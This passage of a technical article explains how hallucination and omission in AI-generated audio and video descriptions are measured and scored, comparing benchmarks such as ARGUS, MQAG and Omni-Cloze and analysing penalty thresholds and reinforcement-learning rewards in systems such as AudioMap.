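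The omission cost comes from swapping the two texts, so that the judge looks for each reference sentence in the generated description. These are some of the approximate results for the 23 models, in per cent:

| Model | Hallucination cost | Omission cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 60 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, with preference training | 45 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 48 | 60 |
| InternVL2 (4 billion parameters) | 80 | not stated |

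Gemini 2.0 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT-Video have similar hallucination costs, but LLaVA-NeXT-Video leaves out far more. A later study, *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026), also shows why both numbers are necessary. When one method discarded 90 per cent of a model's visual input, the hallucination cost fell from 55.1 to 51.5, but the omission cost rose from 73.3 to 79.0. Judged by hallucination cost alone, the model would seem to have improved.

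The hallucination costs are much higher than the error rates on Omni-Cloze, partly because one wrong detail can make a whole sentence fail. If every sentence contained four details and a model got each one right 90 per cent of the time, about 34 per cent of its sentences would contain an error.

Another reason is the treatment of details missing from the reference description. About two thirds of the hallucinations in ARGUS are undetermined sentences, not contradictions. Some are inventions, but others are true, such as the appendix's example of a flower in the background that the human annotator didn't mention. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded errors is undetermined. Rawal and colleagues attribute this to fewer contradictions, but better models may also notice more real details missing from the reference.

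Twenty-six volunteers who watched the videos agreed with the judge on 91.3 per cent of sentences on average. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge had called a sentence a hallucination and the volunteer considered it true. These sentences made up about 8 per cent of the total, which could be a fifth or more of the hallucinations recorded for the best model. The volunteers saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own, which may have increased agreement. Rawal and colleagues argue that the judge's strictness is useful when mistakes have serious consequences, though, like event counting, it penalises the models that detect the most.

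The choice of judge mattered less. On 50 videos, the models' rankings under four other judges correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with their ranking under GPT-4o.

### Comparing answers from a summary and its source

When the source is a document, a language model can read it directly, without a reference text. *MQAG* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks summaries this way. One model writes questions and answers from the summary, and another adds three wrong options to each question. A third model then answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.

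There is no "Not Given" option. Instead, the answering model gives a probability to each of the four options, and Manakul and colleagues measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The measure that worked best on average is the total variation distance:

D = ½ × Σ |P(option, from source) − P(option, from summary)|

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In this invented example, the summary says that the bicycle is red, and the options are red, blue, black and white:

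| Text the model reads | Red | Blue | Black | White | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | |
| Source that says red | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Source that says blue | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Source that gives no colour | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

An even spread therefore serves the same purpose as "Not Given", if the model is uncertain when the source doesn't contain the answer. The summary's score is 1 minus the average distance over all questions.

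Some questions are too unclear to answer even from the summary. To remove them, Manakul and colleagues calculate the entropy H of the probabilities and use 2^H as the effective number of options. This is 1 when one answer is certain and 4 when the probabilities are evenly spread. Dropping questions with more than 2 effective options left 30 to 36 of the original 50.

Of the tested methods, MQAG had the highest correlation with human ratings in four of six tasks. Its correlations were between 0.27 and 0.52 for individual summaries and reached 0.945 for the average scores of whole summarisation systems. The method is therefore better at comparing systems than at judging whether a particular summary is accurate.

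Manakul and colleagues also wrote questions from the source and answered them from the summary, to measure how much of the source the summary covers. On one set of news summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.27 for these questions and 0.51 for those from the summary. This is what one would expect, because the people had rated accuracy, not coverage. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

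MQAG-F1 = 2 × (summary score × source score) / (summary score + source score)

It did slightly better than the summary score alone in only a few comparisons.

### Recall and precision

The ordinary and reversed tests correspond to recall and precision, two standard measures from information retrieval. Accuracy on an ordinary fill-in test estimates recall, the share of required details that a text includes, by treating the blanks as a sample of those details. The share of claims that pass a reversed test estimates precision, the share of details in the text that are correct.

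For example, the bicycle clip has three blanks, but its detailed description makes six claims: a woman, a green coat, unlocking a bicycle, the colour red, a bakery and a barking dog. Four are true.

| Generated text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman unlocks a bicycle outside a shop" | 0/3 = 0% | 3/3 = 100% |
| The detailed description | 1/3 = 33% | 4/6 = 67% |
| The same, with the real cat in the window | 1/3 = 33% | 5/7 = 71% |
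| The same, without the cat but with ten invented claims | 1/3 = 33% | 4/16 = 25% |

The last three descriptions have the same recall, and only precision separates them.

CapProbe's accuracy when answered, R / (R + W), covers only claims that bear on a question, so it is not a measure of precision. It would be the same for the detailed description with or without the ten inventions. Measures that only check whether a text mentions certain objects are even less suitable. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against using them to measure hallucination, because models that write more mention more of the objects and would seem to hallucinate less.

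Whether precision or recall matters more depends on how the text will be used. *CAPEval* (2026) compared ten image-captioning models by training other systems on their captions, changing only which model wrote the captions. Coverage, which corresponds to recall, was more closely related to how well the trained systems understood images, and precision to how well they generated them. A plausible reason is that a system learning to generate images from text learns something wrong from each false detail, while a missing detail does less harm.

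### What each test costs

The ordinary test takes a lot of work to build, but running it on another model takes little work because the same checked blanks can be reused. The reversed test needs no reference text, but it has to be rebuilt for each new description.

| Test | Work done in advance | Work for each generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Cloze | Checked reference text and 30 blanks per clip | One call to a reader |
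| Self-Check Captioning | None | Extracting the claims, then one question about the sound per claim |
| ARGUS | Checked reference description | Comparing all the sentences in both directions |
| MQAG, questions from the summary | None | Writing up to 50 questions and answering each one twice |

Suppose a description makes 60 claims about the sound. At one question per claim, checking one description for each of Omni-Cloze's 2,320 clips would take 139,200 questions, and choosing among four drafts per clip would take about 557,000. Each question also requires a model that can process the clip's audio. MQAG took about 3 seconds per question on an older graphics processor, or two and a half minutes for 50 questions.

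The reversed test's scores are also harder to compare between models, because each model's output determines its questions. A model that states only obvious facts will get easy ones. No annotator has checked any of the questions.

For a benchmark, a sample would be enough. With 400 claims, each from a different description, and 80 per cent of them true, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. People could check 400 claims against the clips, which would avoid relying on a model that may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the descriptions.

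## Combining the rates into one score, and training on it

Developers often need a single score to rank models or to train one. To combine the rates, they have to decide how much worse a false statement is than an omission. That decision also determines how sure a model should be before it mentions a detail.

### When stating a detail pays

Suppose a right choice earns r points, "Not Given" earns o and a wrong choice earns w. A model thinks that the bicycle is blue, with probability p. If it leaves the colour out, it gets o. If it writes "blue", it gets on average

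p × r + (1 − p) × w

Writing "blue" therefore pays when

p > (o − w) / (r − w)

Plain accuracy gives 1 point for a right choice and 0 for anything else, so the probability threshold for writing down a guess is 0, and even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth including. If a wrong choice scores −1 and an omission scores 0, the threshold is 0.5.

Because the three rates add up to 100 per cent, every score of this kind ranks models in the same order as

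accuracy − λ × wrong-choice rate, where λ = (o − w) / (r − o)

Here λ is the price of a wrong choice, measured in right choices, and the threshold is λ / (1 + λ). The table compares five ways of scoring:

| Scoring | Right | Omission | Wrong | λ | Threshold | Threshold if half of false claims match no option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AudioMap's training reward | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
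| Partial credit for declining, four options | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Right minus wrong | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Heavy penalty | 1 | 0 | −9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The last column accounts for false claims that match no option, like the orange bicycle, and so count as omissions. If only a share m of false claims match a distractor, the average penalty for a false claim drops to m × λ, and the threshold becomes mλ / (1 + mλ). With AudioMap's scores and m at one half, the threshold is 0.14. A model would then gain by stating a detail even if it assigns that detail only a one in six probability of being true.

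Even these thresholds are too high for some claims. They assume that a blank covers the detail whether the model gets it right or wrong, which is reasonable for the colour of a bicycle that is certainly there. But if a model isn't sure whether it heard a dog, mentioning one can earn a point if there was a dog and will rarely lose one if there wasn't, because few blanks are about sounds that didn't occur. For such claims the threshold is close to zero under any of these scores.

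### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about tests of language models in general. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", declining to answer is never the best choice, however unlikely the model's guess is to be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for admitting uncertainty, but perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

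OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares this to an exam in which a blank answer guarantees a zero and a wild guess might be lucky. It adds that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence which models look best, and so what developers aim for. (*Nature* published a later version of the research as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).)

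Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. This penalty is the λ that gives a threshold of t: 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, and 9 points for 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

They want the instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adjust its answers to it. Without a stated threshold, a model has to use its own balance between saying more and being right more often, and no model is then best under every penalty unless it never makes a mistake.

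Their examples are mostly single questions with one answer, such as a person's birthday. For longer texts, they suggest counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error, or considering how many falsehoods it contains. A fill-in test already scores each detail separately, and leaving a detail out corresponds to answering "I don't know". The argument therefore applies to accuracy on Omni-Cloze, which gives a model no reason to omit any detail it might have seen.

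The usual prompt, "Describe this image in detail", doesn't state a threshold either. Someone could add "Mention a detail only if you are at least 75 per cent sure of it" and score the results with λ = 3.

### Credit for declining

*CaptionQA* gives partial credit when the reader declines to answer. A right choice earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "Cannot answer from the caption" earns 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of specific options. That is 0.30 with four options and 0.55 with two. Blind guessing earns 1/K on average, so declining is worth slightly more.

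According to *CaptionQA*, this scoring favours precision over hallucinated detail. It does so more than plain accuracy does, but with four options a model still gains on average by stating a detail that has a 40 per cent chance of being right.

The credit also means that an empty description no longer scores zero. When *CaptionQA*'s reader, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, received no description, it declined 92.61 per cent of the questions. On four-option questions, declining that often would earn about 28 points out of 100, and lucky guesses would add roughly 2 more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5 when asked for a very short caption, which is only about a third of the way from the empty description's 30 or so points to 100.

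The supplement to *CaptionQA* reports that model rankings settle after 20 to 40 images per subject area, both with plain accuracy and with the partial credit. The two scores can still rank models differently.

### How the penalty changes the ranking

The published Omni-Cloze results for the version with 2,320 clips show how much the choice matters. The table gives accuracy minus λ times the wrong-choice rate:

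| Description | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Captioner | 56.4 | 46.0 | 25.2 | −37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6 | 38.4 | 28.0 | −3.2 |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 39.5 | 33.5 | 21.5 | −14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.6 | 14.1 | 9.1 | −5.9 |
| video-SALMONN | 3.3 | 2.0 | −0.6 | −8.4 |
| Empty, with a reader that never guesses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Omni-Captioner leads Gemini 2.5 Pro until λ reaches about 2.5, because it has 12.8 points more right choices and 5.2 points more wrong ones (12.8 / 5.2 = 2.46). With its descriptions, the reader answered about 18 percentage points more of the blanks, and on balance 71 per cent of those extra answers were right. Omni-Captioner suits someone who finds details of that reliability useful, while Gemini suits someone who needs them to be 90 per cent reliable. On the larger version of the benchmark, Gemini overtakes Omni-Captioner at a λ of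 about 3.1.

With λ at 9, Omni-Captioner comes last and an empty description scores higher than every model. The models may still be useful to someone who needs 90 per cent reliability, because they weren't told about the penalty. A model that was told could leave out its doubtful details and keep the rest.

The right λ depends on the use. A film archive that wants searchable descriptions might accept several false details to gain another useful one, since people can check the clip before relying on the description. A blind person using a description to cross a road can't check it that way. Publishing the accuracy and the wrong-choice rate separately lets each of them apply their own penalty, whereas a combined score fixes the penalty for everyone.

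### What self-checking gained

The same calculation helps to judge the self-check in *Closing the Verification Loop*, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro revises its first draft after listening to the soundtrack again. The researchers compared the result with two simpler ways of using the same model, on the Omni-Cloze blanks about sound:

| What the model used | Right (%) | Not given (%) | Wrong (%) | Right minus wrong |
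|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and pictures | 59.54 | 37.48 | 2.99 | 56.55 |
| Sound only | 64.08 | 32.52 | 3.40 | 60.69 |
| Sound and pictures, then the self-check | 68.06 | 27.27 | 4.66 | 63.40 |

Compared with the first row, the self-check raised the rate of right choices by 8.5 points and the rate of wrong choices by 1.7 points. This is an improvement unless one wrong choice outweighs about 5 right ones.

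But more than half of the gain in accuracy also appears in the second row, where the model didn't receive the pictures, so a user who only wants to know about the sound could get that part of the gain without any self-check. Compared with the second row, the self-check added 4.0 points of right choices and 1.3 of wrong ones, which lowers the break-even penalty for a wrong choice to about 3.2. The details it added were less reliable than those the model gave without it, since about 76 per cent of the extra answers were right, compared with 95 per cent of the model's answers from sound alone.

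### How AudioMap trains on the blanks

A benchmark's penalty affects which model people choose. If developers also use the benchmark score as a training reward, the penalty changes the model itself. Rong and colleagues used the score this way to train AudioMap, which describes sound recordings and gives the time of each event.

They started from Qwen2.5-Omni and first trained it to imitate 43,870 detailed descriptions, nearly all of whose wording came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce the ones that earn a high reward. This stage used 12,500 clips, with the sound only:

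1. For each clip, the researchers prepare blanks about details that a listener could check, such as a speaker's tone or the order of two sounds. Each blank has a right answer and three distractors in random order, and option E is always "Not given".
2. The model writes eight descriptions of the clip, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. A reader, Qwen3.6-27B, fills the blanks from each description. It is "frozen", meaning that it doesn't change during training.
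4. A right choice earns 1 point, "Not given" loses 0.5 and a wrong choice loses 1. The average over the blanks is the main part of the reward.
5. A smaller part of the reward discourages very long descriptions.
6. The training program subtracts the average reward of the eight descriptions from each one's reward and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes the wording of the better descriptions more likely and that of the worse ones less likely, while a further term limits how far the model can drift from where it started.

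In the bicycle clip, the description with the red bicycle and the bakery has one right choice, one omission and one wrong choice, so it scores (1 − 0.5 − 1) / 3, or −0.17. Without the word "red", it would have one right choice and two omissions and score 0. The plain description of a woman, a bicycle and a shop scores −0.5. Training on these scores would favour the detailed description without the false colour. Accuracy alone would give the first two descriptions the same score, so training on it would not discourage the word "red". Neither score would penalise the imaginary dog.

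Rong and colleagues intended the scores to discourage speculation, and the scores do this more than plain accuracy does. But the half-point penalty for omissions encourages speculation by lowering the threshold for stating a detail from 0.5 to 0.25.

The limit on length is mild. The length part of the reward is 1 for descriptions of up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, and then falls steadily to 0 at 3,072 tokens. It has a weight of 0.2, so a description of 2,560 tokens loses 0.1 points. If a clip has thirty blanks, turning one omission into a right choice adds 0.05 points, so two such details would make up for the 512 extra tokens. Below 2,048 tokens, the reward does not penalize padding or invented details that no blank covers.

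After 6,000 clips, the researchers added a reward for timing. The reader receives the name of an event and searches the description for when it happens. The reward is the time the stated and true intervals share, divided by the total time they cover. If a bell rings from 10 to 20 seconds and the description gives 15 to 25, the intervals overlap for 5 seconds out of 15, and the reward is 0.33.

### Comparing the rewards

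To test the design, Rong and colleagues trained versions of the model with other rewards. One was an overall score from a judging model, a language model that compared the description with the reference text. Another was based on a checklist of items the description should contain. They expected an overall score to reflect the judging model's stylistic biases, and a checklist to encourage models to repeat keywords.

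All figures are accuracies or scores out of 100. The Omni-Cloze column covers the blanks about sound. For MMAR and MMAU, a reader uses the description to answer questions about a recording. TACOS measures timing.

| Training | Omni-Cloze | MMAR | MMAU | TACOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-Omni) | 28.0 | 50.8 | 62.8 | 45.7 |
| Imitation only | 59.7 | 60.6 | 70.6 | 54.6 |
| Then a judge's overall score | 58.7 | 62.9 | 70.2 | 58.1 |
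| Then a checklist | 61.1 | 61.2 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| Then blanks, without unequal penalties | 63.4 | 62.6 | 72.0 | 56.3 |
| Then the full reward, with a smaller reader (Qwen3-8B) | 62.7 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| Then the full reward | 64.6 | 63.3 | 72.4 | 57.4 |

The model gained 36.6 points on Omni-Cloze, 31.7 from imitation and 4.9 from the full reward. With the reward for blanks alone, it reached 62.7. Adding the timing reward raised the score to 64.6, and adding the limit on length did not change it.

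The full reward beat the checklist by 3.5 points, but this may overstate the advantage of blanks. Rong and colleagues don't say whether the checklist version also had the timing reward. If it didn't, it is fairer to compare the checklist with blanks alone, which scored 62.7 and led by 1.6 points.

The choice of reader made a modest difference. Training with other readers of 24 to 27 billion parameters, from Alibaba, Google and Mistral, gave scores of 63.4 to 64.4 on Omni-Cloze. Training with the smaller Qwen3-8B hurt timing most, leaving the trained model slightly worse there than after imitation alone.

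Rong and colleagues take the drop in accuracy from 64.6 to 63.4 without unequal penalties as support for punishing wrong choices more than omissions. Accuracy is a strange measure for this, because it treats the two alike. If the version without unequal penalties used equal ones instead, as its name suggests, it was in effect trained on accuracy and might be expected to score at least as well. Perhaps the unequal penalties helped the model learn by giving different scores to descriptions that would otherwise have tied. The difference could also be chance, since the table gives one result per version without error bars.

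The wrong-choice rate would show whether the penalty reduced false statements, but Rong and colleagues report only accuracy on Omni-Cloze. The full reward could have lowered or raised the wrong-choice rate. Their listeners rated AudioMap's correctness above Gemini 2.5 Pro's but didn't compare AudioMap with versions trained on other rewards.

### Training on accuracy alone

The training reward in *Closing the Verification Loop* has no penalty for wrong choices. A language model turns each reference description into 20 to 30 questions with a "Not given" option, and the reward is the share of questions that a reader answers correctly from the generated description. The threshold for stating a detail is therefore zero, meaning that stating it raises the expected reward if it has any chance of being right.

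The researchers compare four descriptions of each clip: three written by the model and the reference description. The questions come from the reference, so the reference's reward should be close to 1. Suppose the model's three drafts score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average of all four is then 0.7, so training makes the reference more likely and the two weaker drafts less likely, but has no effect on the best draft. The model mostly learns to imitate the reference and avoid its own drafts, and it was already trained to do much of this in the imitation stage.

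This may be one reason why the reward did so little. Alone, it raised accuracy on the Omni-Cloze blanks about sound by 0.18 points, from 57.10 to 57.28 per cent. The method's other component gives less weight in training to words that the model remains uncertain about through most of its layers and settles on abruptly in the last one or two. The researchers used this pattern because they had seen it in an example of a hallucinated word. This component alone added 1.49 points, and the two together added 1.82.

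The result isn't strong evidence against fill-in rewards in general. This stage used only 1,000 clips, compared with 12,500 for AudioMap, and three new drafts per clip instead of eight.

Some rewards of this kind leave out the "Not given" option. *LineupRL* (2026), a study of models that describe charts, uses one as a point of comparison, based on an earlier method called CapRL. A model writes ten questions per chart, each with four options, and the reward is the share that a frozen reader gets right. (The model often gave confident but wrong answers to its own questions, so the researchers had a program check them against the chart's data.)

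Without the "Not given" option, a false statement can score lower than an omission. If the reader has to guess when the description doesn't give the answer, an omission earns 0.25 points on average, while a false statement that matches a distractor earns nothing. The threshold is then 0.25, the same as AudioMap's. Adding "Not given" and scoring it as zero lowers the threshold to zero, so an option meant to separate omission from hallucination can encourage hallucination if the reward scores both the same.

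### When the reward and the test share a format

A model trained on fill-in questions should do well on a fill-in test, partly because it has learned to include more of what it hears. It may also have learned which details question-writers usually choose, or how to phrase a detail so that the reader finds it. *Closing the Verification Loop* acknowledges that, apart from where the questions come from, its reward is "structurally identical" to the tests in which a reader answers questions from a description.

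Both trained models started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni and improved far more on Omni-Cloze than on questions written for other purposes. The figures are for descriptions based on sound alone:

| Test | AudioMap, before and after all training | Self-Check Captioning, before and after all training |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Cloze, sound | 28.0 → 64.6 | 25.8 → 59.3 |
| MMAR | 50.8 → 63.3 | 51.8 → 57.0 |
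| MMAU | 62.8 → 72.4 | 65.2 → 68.3 |

Much of this contrast has causes other than format. Omni-Cloze covers small details that the original model seldom mentioned, while many of the other questions are about things even a short description includes. Most of AudioMap's gain also came from imitation, before any fill-in reward was used.

The comparison between rewards is more informative because those versions of the model had the same imitation training. The model trained on the full fill-in reward beat the one trained on the judge's overall score by 5.9 points on Omni-Cloze, 2.2 on MMAU and 0.4 on MMAR, and lost by 0.7 on TACOS. After imitation training, training on the judge's score lowered the model's Omni-Cloze result by a point but raised its MMAR and TACOS results by 2.3 and 3.5 points. At least part of the fill-in reward's large advantage on Omni-Cloze is therefore specific to that kind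 of test.

*Closing the Verification Loop* also tried a test without questions. Before and after the second stage of training, the model described all 1,045 recordings in the evaluation part of Clotho, a collection of sounds with five short human captions each. The researchers used five automatic measures, and all of them improved:

| Measure | What it compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
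| Best-chunk CLAP | The sound and the best-matching part of the text | 0.460 | 0.492 |
| Mean-chunk CLAP | The sound and all parts of the text, on average | 0.283 | 0.311 |
| RefAlign-F1 | The text and the human captions, in both directions | 0.607 | 0.612 |
| SBERT | One selected sentence and the human captions | 0.413 | 0.436 |
| FENSE | The same, with a check on fluency | 0.401 | 0.433 |

Best-chunk CLAP, SBERT and FENSE provide little evidence about hallucination, because each scores the most favourable part of the text and false sentences elsewhere don't lower the score. Mean-chunk CLAP is more informative because it compares every part with the recording itself. Its rise suggests that the training didn't improve the Omni-Cloze score by filling descriptions with irrelevant sounds, though a measure of general similarity may miss a wrong detail, such as a man's voice in place of a woman's.

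The Clotho test also can't show whether the fill-in reward carries over to ordinary descriptions, because it compares the model only before and after both components of the method were applied. On Omni-Cloze, nearly all of the improvement came from the component other than the reward, which gives some words less weight. Testing on Clotho the version trained with the reward alone would show whether the reward carries over.

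Changing the reward could reduce the problem. *CCCaption* (2026) rewards image descriptions for both recall and precision, so mentioning a dog that isn't in the image lowers the reward even if no question asks about a dog.
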